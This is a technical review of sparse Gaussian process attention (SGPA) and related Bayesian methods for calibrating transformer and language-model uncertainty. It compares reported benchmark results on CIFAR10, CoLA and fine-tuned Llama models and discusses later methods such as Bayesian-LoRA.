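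On CIFAR10, SGPA has a lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) than mean-field inference, 0.697 against 0.800, which supports Chen and Li's argument. On CIFAR100 without augmentation, mean-field inference has the lower NLL, 2.42 against 2.56, despite its much lower accuracy. The argument therefore holds for users who mainly need correct answers, but whether it holds for those who need usable probabilities depends on the data.

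### Corrupted images and unfamiliar sentences

CIFAR10-C consists of CIFAR10 test images with noise, blur and other distortions at five levels of severity. At the highest severity, SGPA was clearly better calibrated than plain kernel attention, with an ECE of 0.2562 against 0.4355, but its confidence was still far too high to rely on. SGPA was right 48% of the time and the plain network 49%. If both models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was 74% and 92% respectively.

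| Method, CIFAR10-C at severity 5 | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 53.5% | 5.26 |
| Plain kernel attention | 48.6% | 4.50 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 49.8% | 3.11 |
| Deep ensemble | 52.5% | 2.64 |
| SNGP | 50.1% | 2.53 |
| SGPA | 48.3% | 2.38 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 48.3% | 2.15 |
| Ensemble of SGPA models | 51.7% | 1.93 |
| Mean-field inference | 47.8% | 1.70 |

Giving every class a probability of 0.1 would result in an NLL of 2.30, slightly better than SGPA's. The case against mean-field inference is weak here, because it is only half a percentage point less accurate than SGPA and has a much lower NLL. Its NLL is lower than SGPA's from the second level of severity onwards. Mean-field inference underfits clean images, so it has less accuracy to lose when they deteriorate.

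Softmax attention lost less accuracy than SGPA as distortion increased. It was less accurate on clean images (74.4% against 77.9%) but five points more accurate at severity 5. Plain kernel attention lost accuracy just as SGPA did, so the cause is probably the kernel, not the treatment of uncertainty. The unnormalised RBF kernel gives small weights to tokens that are far apart, and distortions may increase the distance between tokens.

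Chen and Li left temperature scaling out of the tests on corrupted images. This omission matters because out-of-distribution data give SGPA its best chance of improving on temperature scaling.

For text, they used 516 CoLA sentences that the data set's creators had set aside as OOD examples. SGPA had a correlation score of 22.9 and an ECE of 0.2257, compared with 18.6 and 0.2909 for plain kernel attention. SNGP's correlation score was slightly higher than SGPA's, at 23.6, but the standard errors of about 1.6 are too large to separate the two. The Laplace method again had by far the lowest ECE, 0.0361. None of the methods became much worse calibrated than on the ordinary CoLA sentences, so this test is weaker evidence about robustness than the corrupted images are.

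### Detecting images from other data sets

AUROC is the usual measure of how well a model's uncertainty identifies out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which belong to none of its classes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Chen and Li tested out-of-distribution detection by pairing models trained on CIFAR10 or CIFAR100 with images from three other sources: the other CIFAR set, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and mini-ImageNet (photographs of varied objects). They ranked the methods on each of the six pairings, averaged the ranks, and concluded from the averages that SGPA improves detection.

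An average rank does not show how large the differences are, and it can hide failures on particular data. In some of the SVHN tests, SGPA was worse than plain kernel attention at detecting the house numbers. House numbers look very different from the animals and vehicles of CIFAR10, so a method whose variance rises with distance from the training data should detect them well. The network may have mapped them close to the global keys, but the means and the final classifier also affect the prediction and could explain the result.

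CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 are harder to tell apart because both contain small photographs of everyday subjects. For models trained on CIFAR100 with data augmentation, the AUROC on CIFAR10 images stayed between about 0.6 and 0.75 for every method. Even the best method would often have been more uncertain about an image from CIFAR100, the dataset it was trained on, than about one from CIFAR10.

### The effect of data augmentation

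Data augmentation trains a network on randomly altered copies of its images, such as flipped, blurred or grey versions. It is standard practice for image transformers, which otherwise overfit small data sets. Chen and Li ran the image experiments with and without it. The CIFAR100 comparison is cleaner because the network stayed the same size, whereas the augmented CIFAR10 runs also used a larger network.

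| CIFAR100 | Accuracy, no augmentation | NLL, no augmentation | Accuracy, augmentation | NLL, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain kernel attention | 52.2% | 4.39 | 60.5% | 1.53 |
| With temperature scaling | 52.2% | 2.59 | 60.5% | 1.45 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 53.4% | 2.71 | 61.5% | 1.43 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 50.8% | 3.30 | 59.9% | 1.47 |
| SGPA | 53.0% | 2.56 | 61.5% | 1.45 |
| Deep ensemble | 58.2% | 2.49 | 64.7% | 1.30 |

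Data augmentation alone improved plain kernel attention far more than SGPA did, and raised accuracy by eight points. With augmentation, SGPA's advantage in NLL over the plain network shrank from 1.83 to 0.08. Temperature scaling and dropout did about as well as SGPA in NLL, and they and the Laplace method had lower ECE. Much of SGPA's benefit in the unaugmented tests therefore came from correcting severe overfitting, which can be corrected with less computation.

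On CIFAR10 with augmentation, SGPA still had a very low ECE of 0.0086. Its NLL was 0.449, compared with 0.470 for plain kernel attention and 0.454 for dropout, but these differences were not much larger than the standard errors. Softmax attention was now considerably more accurate, at 89.0% compared with SGPA's 84.8%, which means SGPA made about 38% more mistakes. On CIFAR100, however, softmax attention was slightly less accurate than SGPA, at 59.8%.

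Chen and Li report an ECE of 0.1526 for the softmax network on CIFAR10, which would make it far worse calibrated than SGPA. That figure is surprisingly high and may be a mistake. The network is wrong on 11.0% of the images, so overconfidence can contribute at most 0.110 to its ECE, and at least 0.04 would have to come from underconfidence. However, the softmax network also has a worse NLL than SGPA, at 0.607, even though it is more accurate.

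The experiments omit the most useful comparison for someone choosing a CIFAR10 classifier, which is between SGPA and softmax attention with temperature scaling. Chen and Li applied temperature scaling only to kernel attention. Scaling softmax attention would have kept its 89.0% accuracy and might have removed much of its overconfidence with almost no extra computation.

### A deep ensemble at similar cost

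Training SGPA on CIFAR10 with the full schedule takes about 3.9 times as much computation as training one plain network, so the fair comparison is with an ensemble of about four such networks.

Chen and Li do not state how many networks their deep ensembles contain. They trained each model five times but report no standard errors for the ensembles, which suggests that they averaged all five runs to form one ensemble. An ensemble of four would probably have done slightly worse than one of five, but not by enough to change how the methods compare in accuracy.

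| CIFAR10, no augmentation | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGPA | 77.9% | 0.0589 | 0.697 |
| Deep ensemble | 82.4% | 0.0504 | 0.693 |
| Ensemble of SGPA models | 81.7% | 0.0184 | 0.566 |

The ensemble is 4.5 points more accurate than SGPA and slightly better calibrated, with nearly the same NLL. With data augmentation, the ensemble's NLL is also lower, at 0.406 versus 0.449 on CIFAR10 and 1.30 versus 1.45 on CIFAR100. For ordinary test images, a user with this much computing time would do better to train several plain networks.

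On corrupted images, SGPA had a lower negative log-likelihood than the ensemble from the second severity level onwards, though the ensemble was more accurate at every level. SGPA also beat the ensemble on ZINC, with a mean absolute error of 0.434 against 0.471.

An ensemble of SGPA models has the best calibration on unaugmented CIFAR10. Its ECE is 0.0184, about a third of the deep ensemble's, and its accuracy is less than a point lower. With five members, though, it would take about as much training as 20 plain networks. Chen and Li did not train a plain ensemble of that size or apply temperature scaling to their deep ensemble, so it is unclear how much of the improvement requires SGPA.

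Chen and Li report no ensemble results for the two text tasks. On CoLA, SGPA takes only about 13% longer to train than a plain network, so training an ensemble of even two networks would take longer. SGPA's extra training time is easiest to justify on this task, but dropout was just as well calibrated and adds no training time.

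## Later versions and use with large language models

SGPA needs one shared matrix for queries and keys, and its running time grows at least quadratically with the length of the input. In 2024 Yingyi Chen and colleagues addressed both restrictions with KEP-SVGP, which splits an asymmetric attention matrix into two sets of singular vectors and fits a sparse Gaussian process to each set. It saves time by keeping only a few vectors.

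Two later groups trained SGPA themselves, providing a check on Chen and Li's results. Each was proposing a rival method and had more reason to tune that method than SGPA, so a poor result for SGPA in their tables is weaker evidence than a good one.

### Separate matrices for queries and keys

Bui and colleagues replace SGPA's single Gaussian process with two correlated ones. They start from one latent process $z_o$ with an RBF kernel $\kappa_o$. Feeding it differently transformed tokens gives one function for queries and another for keys:

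$$z_q(x)=\sigma_q\,z_o(W_qx),\qquad z_k(x)=\sigma_k\,z_o(W_kx)$$

The covariance between the query function at one token and the key function at another is then

$$\text{Cov}\bigl[z_q(x),z_k(x')\bigr]=\sigma_q\sigma_k\,\kappa_o(W_qx,\,W_kx')$$

Swapping the tokens can change this number without causing a contradiction. The kernel values that conflicted in the earlier example, 0.01 and 1, now belong to different pairs of function values. The value 0.01 is for the query function at the first token and the key function at the second, and the value 1 is for the query function at the second token and the key function at the first.

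The layer treats a rescaled version of the values as noisy observations of the key function. From these it infers the latent function at a set of points $o$, and from the latent function it predicts the query function. The result is kernel attention with an asymmetric weight matrix:

$$F=K_{qo}\,(K_{oo}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}K_{ok}\,v$$

The exact version inverts matrices whose dimensions equal the sequence length. A sparse version with 16 inducing points brings the time per training epoch on CIFAR10 close to SGPA's and uses less memory.

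The correlated layer also uses uncertainty differently from SGPA, where each layer adds random noise scaled to its variance. The correlated layer passes only its mean to the next layer. Its uncertainty enters the training loss as a penalty, which is low when the two processes assign high probability to the layer's own inputs and outputs.

Bui and colleagues tested the methods on the distorted photographs of CIFAR10-C. The last column is the maximum calibration error (MCE).

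| CIFAR10-C, average over distortions | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | MCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGPA | 59.7% | 2.63 | 0.487 | 0.593 |
| Kernel attention, shared matrix | 59.9% | 2.59 | 0.292 | 0.456 |
| Kernel attention, separate matrices | 60.3% | 2.88 | 0.304 | 0.470 |
| Correlated GP, exact | 58.6% | 1.52 | 0.192 | 0.324 |
| Correlated GP, sparse | 61.7% | 1.79 | 0.249 | 0.421 |

On these figures, SGPA was no better calibrated than plain kernel attention with a shared matrix, the method it is supposed to improve on, whereas Chen and Li had found a large improvement. But SGPA's ECE of 0.487 is hard to believe, because the model is wrong on only 40.3% of the images and overconfidence cannot add more to ECE than the error rate. Chen and Li reported an ECE of 0.256 for SGPA even at the highest severity. NLL is probably more reliable here, and the two methods are tied on it.

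The separate matrices made plain kernel attention slightly more accurate but slightly worse calibrated, so most of the new method's gain probably comes from the training penalty.

On CoLA's out-of-distribution sentences, the exact version had a correlation score of 27.0 and an NLL of 0.749, compared with 22.5 and 0.876 for SGPA. The sparse version, which is the practical one for long inputs, had a worse NLL than both, at 2.24.

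### Attention in linear time

Mahfoozi and colleagues treat the keys in a sequence as the training inputs of an ordinary GP, the values as noisy observations, and the queries as test inputs. This would require inverting an $L\times L$ matrix for a sequence of $L$ tokens, so they use random Fourier features to avoid that inversion.

The method relies on a theorem about kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, such as the RBF kernel. Any such kernel is an average of cosine waves over random frequencies. One can therefore draw $M/2$ frequencies and describe each token by the sines and cosines at those frequencies, which gives a vector of $M$ numbers. The product of two such vectors approximates the kernel value. If the rows of the $L\times M$ matrix $\Phi$ are these vectors, the kernel matrix is roughly $\Phi\Phi^{\top}$, and a standard identity, the Woodbury identity,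 gives

$$(\Phi\Phi^{\top}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}I-\frac{1}{\sigma^4}\,\Phi\Bigl(I+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Phi^{\top}\Phi\Bigr)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}$$

The left side requires inverting an $L\times L$ matrix, but the right side requires inverting only an $M\times M$ one. For example, with two tokens, one feature that equals 1 for both, and $\sigma^2=1$, the matrix to invert on the left has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, while on the right it is just the number 3. Both sides equal the matrix with 2/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere.

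The computation takes on the order of $LM^2$ operations, where $L$ is the number of tokens and $M$ is the number of features. With 4,096 tokens and 64 features, that is about 17 million, compared with 69 billion for $L^3$.

A drawback of the random-feature layer is that it has no global keys to summarise the training set and compares tokens only with others in the same sequence. In its main version queries and keys are the same vectors, so every token counts as its own training input and its variance cannot exceed $\sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$, or 0.09 when $\sigma^2=0.1$. The variance is highest for tokens that look unlike the rest of their image. Consistent with this, Mahfoozi and colleagues showed that adding noise to 12 of an image's 256 patches raised the variance mainly around those patches. An image full of unfamiliar patches would still get a low variance if the patches all resembled one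 another.

Their results on ordinary CIFAR10 images nevertheless favour the new layer:

| CIFAR10 | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 71.5% | 0.837 | 0.065 |
| Softmax attention with temperature scaling | 71.5% | 0.814 | 0.062 |
| SNGP | 72.7% | 0.807 | 0.063 |
| SGPA | 66.5% | 0.948 | 0.025 |
| Random-feature GP attention | 75.9% | 0.713 | 0.046 |

SGPA has the best ECE but the worst accuracy and NLL. Chen and Li had objected to mean-field inference for the same combination of good calibration and reduced accuracy.

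SGPA probably could have done better in this test, since Chen and Li reached 77.9% with it. Mahfoozi and colleagues cut each image into 256 tokens instead of 64 and gave SGPA 16 global keys per head, where Chen and Li's rule of thumb would give about 64. They also trained all the methods on the same schedule, while Chen and Li started SGPA from a trained kernel-attention network. SGPA did better on text, where it correctly classified 68.0% of newsgroup posts by topic, against 65.4% for softmax attention, and had a lower ECE (0.134 against 0.158).

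The two re-runs gave conflicting results on distorted images. On the most severely distorted images, Mahfoozi and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.161 for SGPA, 0.209 for softmax attention and 0.160 for their own layer. This supports Chen and Li's claim that SGPA improves calibration on distorted images, but SGPA was six points less accurate than softmax attention and had a slightly worse NLL.

### What keeps SGPA out of large language models

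All these models are small. Chen and Li's text classifiers had one or two attention layers, whereas a large language model has dozens. Developers pretrain a large language model on a huge collection of text, then adapt it to specific uses. They cannot simply apply SGPA to such a model, because its queries and keys were trained for softmax attention. Chen and Li point out that no pretrained model uses SGPA's kernel. They lacked the resources to pretrain one and left that to future work.

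They also left decoders to future work. A decoder generates text one token at a time, and each token can depend only on earlier ones. SGPA's variance formula would still work, since it depends only on the query and the global keys, but the mean would need a different set of input-dependent keys at each position.

Sampling would be more demanding for a decoder than for a classifier. To average ten passes, a decoder would have to run ten times for every token it generates. It would also have to store ten sets of keys and values for the earlier tokens, because above the first layer the random noise makes them differ between passes.

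Even a well-calibrated decoder's probabilities would not measure how likely an answer is to be true. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give a probability of 0.6 to starting with "Canberra" and 0.4 to starting with "The", but this uncertainty is only about wording, because both openings lead to the same answer. A model that predicts text accurately will also give a high probability to a popular misconception if people often write it down. Class labels avoid the wording problem because each has only one form, so good results on labels are weak evidence of how well a method would work on free text.

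### Whether large models need Bayesian methods

Li and 24 co-authors make a general case for Bayesian deep learning in *Position* (Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues, 2024). They argue that deep learning research concentrates on accuracy with large image and language data sets, and neglects uncertainty, scientific data, and tasks in which a model keeps learning or chooses its own training examples. They think Bayesian methods have advantages in all of these neglected areas, but accept that obstacles remain.

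In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) wrote that the benefit of Bayesian methods in pretraining is unclear, because the data sets are very large and large pretrained models already seem reasonably well calibrated. They cite Chen and Li as an example of such work, although Chen and Li trained small networks from scratch. The objection is persuasive for common topics, but even a huge data set may contain few examples of a rare one.

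Yang and colleagues prefer to apply Bayesian methods to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained model to a task, because fine-tuning often leaves the model overconfident. One of them, Laurence Aitchison, also co-wrote the 2024 paper, so the two positions are compatible. The discussion continued at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, where participants in a November 2024 seminar reconsidered the role of Bayesian methods in modern AI.

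### Sparse Gaussian process ideas in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each pretrained weight matrix $W$ as it is and learns a small correction:

$$W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and $r=9$, LoRA learns about 74,000 numbers instead of 17 million.

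*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes $A$ and $B$ random. A 9 × 9 matrix $U$ controls each of them, much as a few inducing points control a sparse GP. Training learns a probability distribution for $U$. This distribution starts as a Gaussian, and a normalizing flow (a learned invertible function) gives it a more flexible shape. To sample $A$, the method draws $U$, multiplies it on both sides by learned matrices to reach the right size, and adds Gaussian noise. Each draw produces a slightly different language model, and Lin and colleagues average the predictions of four.

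The design builds on a 2021 method by Ritter, Kukla, Zhang and Li, but it represents uncertainty in the weights, whereas SGPA represents it in the attention outputs. It has no kernel that compares a new input with the training data, so nothing in its formulas makes uncertainty rise as inputs get further from that data.

Bayesian-LoRA works with existing pretrained models and adds little overhead. It adds 0.42 million parameters to LoRA's 4.48 million, takes 1.23 times as long to train and needs almost no extra memory. Averaging four samples takes 2.8 times as long as one ordinary prediction.

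Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on six sets of multiple-choice or yes/no questions. They then took the model trained on one of these sets, OBQA, and tested it on exam questions from other subjects. The table gives the ECE. "Laplace" is Yang and colleagues' method, which fits a Gaussian around the LoRA weights after ordinary training.

| Test questions | LoRA | Temperature scaling | Laplace | Bayesian-LoRA |
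|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande-S | 0.308 | 0.128 | 0.078 | 0.049 |
| WinoGrande-M | 0.249 | 0.063 | 0.048 | 0.030 |
| ARC-C | 0.261 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.092 |
| ARC-E | 0.089 | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.053 |
| OBQA | 0.098 | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.057 |
| BoolQ | 0.074 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| OBQA model on computer science | 0.342 | 0.164 | 0.145 | 0.111 |
| OBQA model on engineering | 0.384 | 0.161 | 0.128 | 0.204 |
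| OBQA model on law | 0.352 | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.165 |
| OBQA model on health | 0.342 | 0.174 | 0.176 | 0.129 |

On questions like those in training, Bayesian-LoRA beats plain LoRA on all six datasets, but the Laplace method does better than Bayesian-LoRA on four of them and temperature scaling does better on two. On unfamiliar subjects, Bayesian-LoRA is best in three of four cases. This suggests that a Bayesian method can be worth using on such subjects, though an ECE of 0.11 to 0.20 is still high. SGPA still lacks a similar comparison with temperature scaling on shifted data.

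Bayesian-LoRA's largest improvement was on WinoGrande-S, where it reduced NLL from plain LoRA's 2.75 to 0.79. Plain LoRA was a very weak baseline there, however. Each question has two possible answers, and giving them equal probability yields an NLL of 0.69, which is better than either method. Temperature scaling reached 0.68.

Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger models on mathematics problems and measured calibration on the worked solutions. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the ECE fell from 0.122 to 0.058, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.107. For a 30-billion-parameter model, which uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, the ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.063. Accuracy did not fall for either model.

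### Uncertainty about examples in a prompt

Chen and Li have since moved to methods that leave the language model unchanged. Both co-wrote *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025). In in-context learning, a user puts a few worked examples in the prompt and the model infers the task from them. The paper's method splits the uncertainty of the model's prediction into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the task and remains however many examples the model sees, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too few examples.

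The usual Bayesian calculation needs samples of the parameters that describe the task, and a language model does not provide these. Jayasekera and colleagues instead add an auxiliary question $Z$ to the examples $D$ and let the model supply possible answers $U$. They treat each answer as one more example and recompute the entropy $H$, a measure of uncertainty, of the prediction $y^*$ for the real question $x^*$. They then average over the answers:

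$$V_a=\mathbb{E}_{U}\bigl[H(y^*\mid x^*,Z,U,D)\bigr]$$

Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal chances. The entropy of the next toss is 0.69 nats. One imagined toss reveals which coin it is, so the entropy drops to 0, which means all the uncertainty was epistemic. A fair coin also has an entropy of 0.69 nats, but an imagined toss doesn't change it, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric.

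If the model's predictions are consistent, $V_a$ is never below the true aleatoric uncertainty, because an extra example can remove only epistemic uncertainty. The method therefore computes $V_a$ for several auxiliary questions and keeps the lowest value. Subtracting this value from the total entropy gives a lower bound on the epistemic part. For text, a second language model writes the auxiliary questions by rephrasing the real one.

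Language models are not fully consistent. Their predictions can depend on the order of the examples, and adding an imagined example can shift the average prediction, which should not happen. Jayasekera and colleagues average over shuffled orders and discard auxiliary questions that shift the prediction too much. They acknowledge that passing these checks does not guarantee Bayesian behaviour.

On simple artificial tasks, the method behaved much like a Gaussian process. Epistemic uncertainty was low near the examples, rose with distance from them and fell as the prompt grew. The practical tests gave more mixed results. In one, a language model repeatedly chose among five buttons with different chances of a reward. Exploring by epistemic instead of total uncertainty lowered the average loss in the worst 30% of runs in all six settings, in one case from 0.199 to 0.092. But a standard algorithm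 that uses no language model did better in five of the six.

Another test used epistemic uncertainty to recognise questions from a different data set. Epistemic uncertainty did better than total uncertainty in four of six pairings, but its AUROC was worse than chance in three of the six.

The method also needs many model calls. By a rough count, a single prediction with 20 auxiliary questions and yes/no answers takes 60 calls, not counting any shuffling.

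It covers only numbers and short class labels. For free text, Jayasekera and colleagues suggest combining it with methods that take meaning into account. These typically sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing and measure how widely the answers spread over the groups. A 2025 survey of uncertainty in language models by Shorinwa and colleagues also covers methods that use token probabilities, ask the model to state its confidence or examine its internal activity. None of these methods requires a new attention layer.
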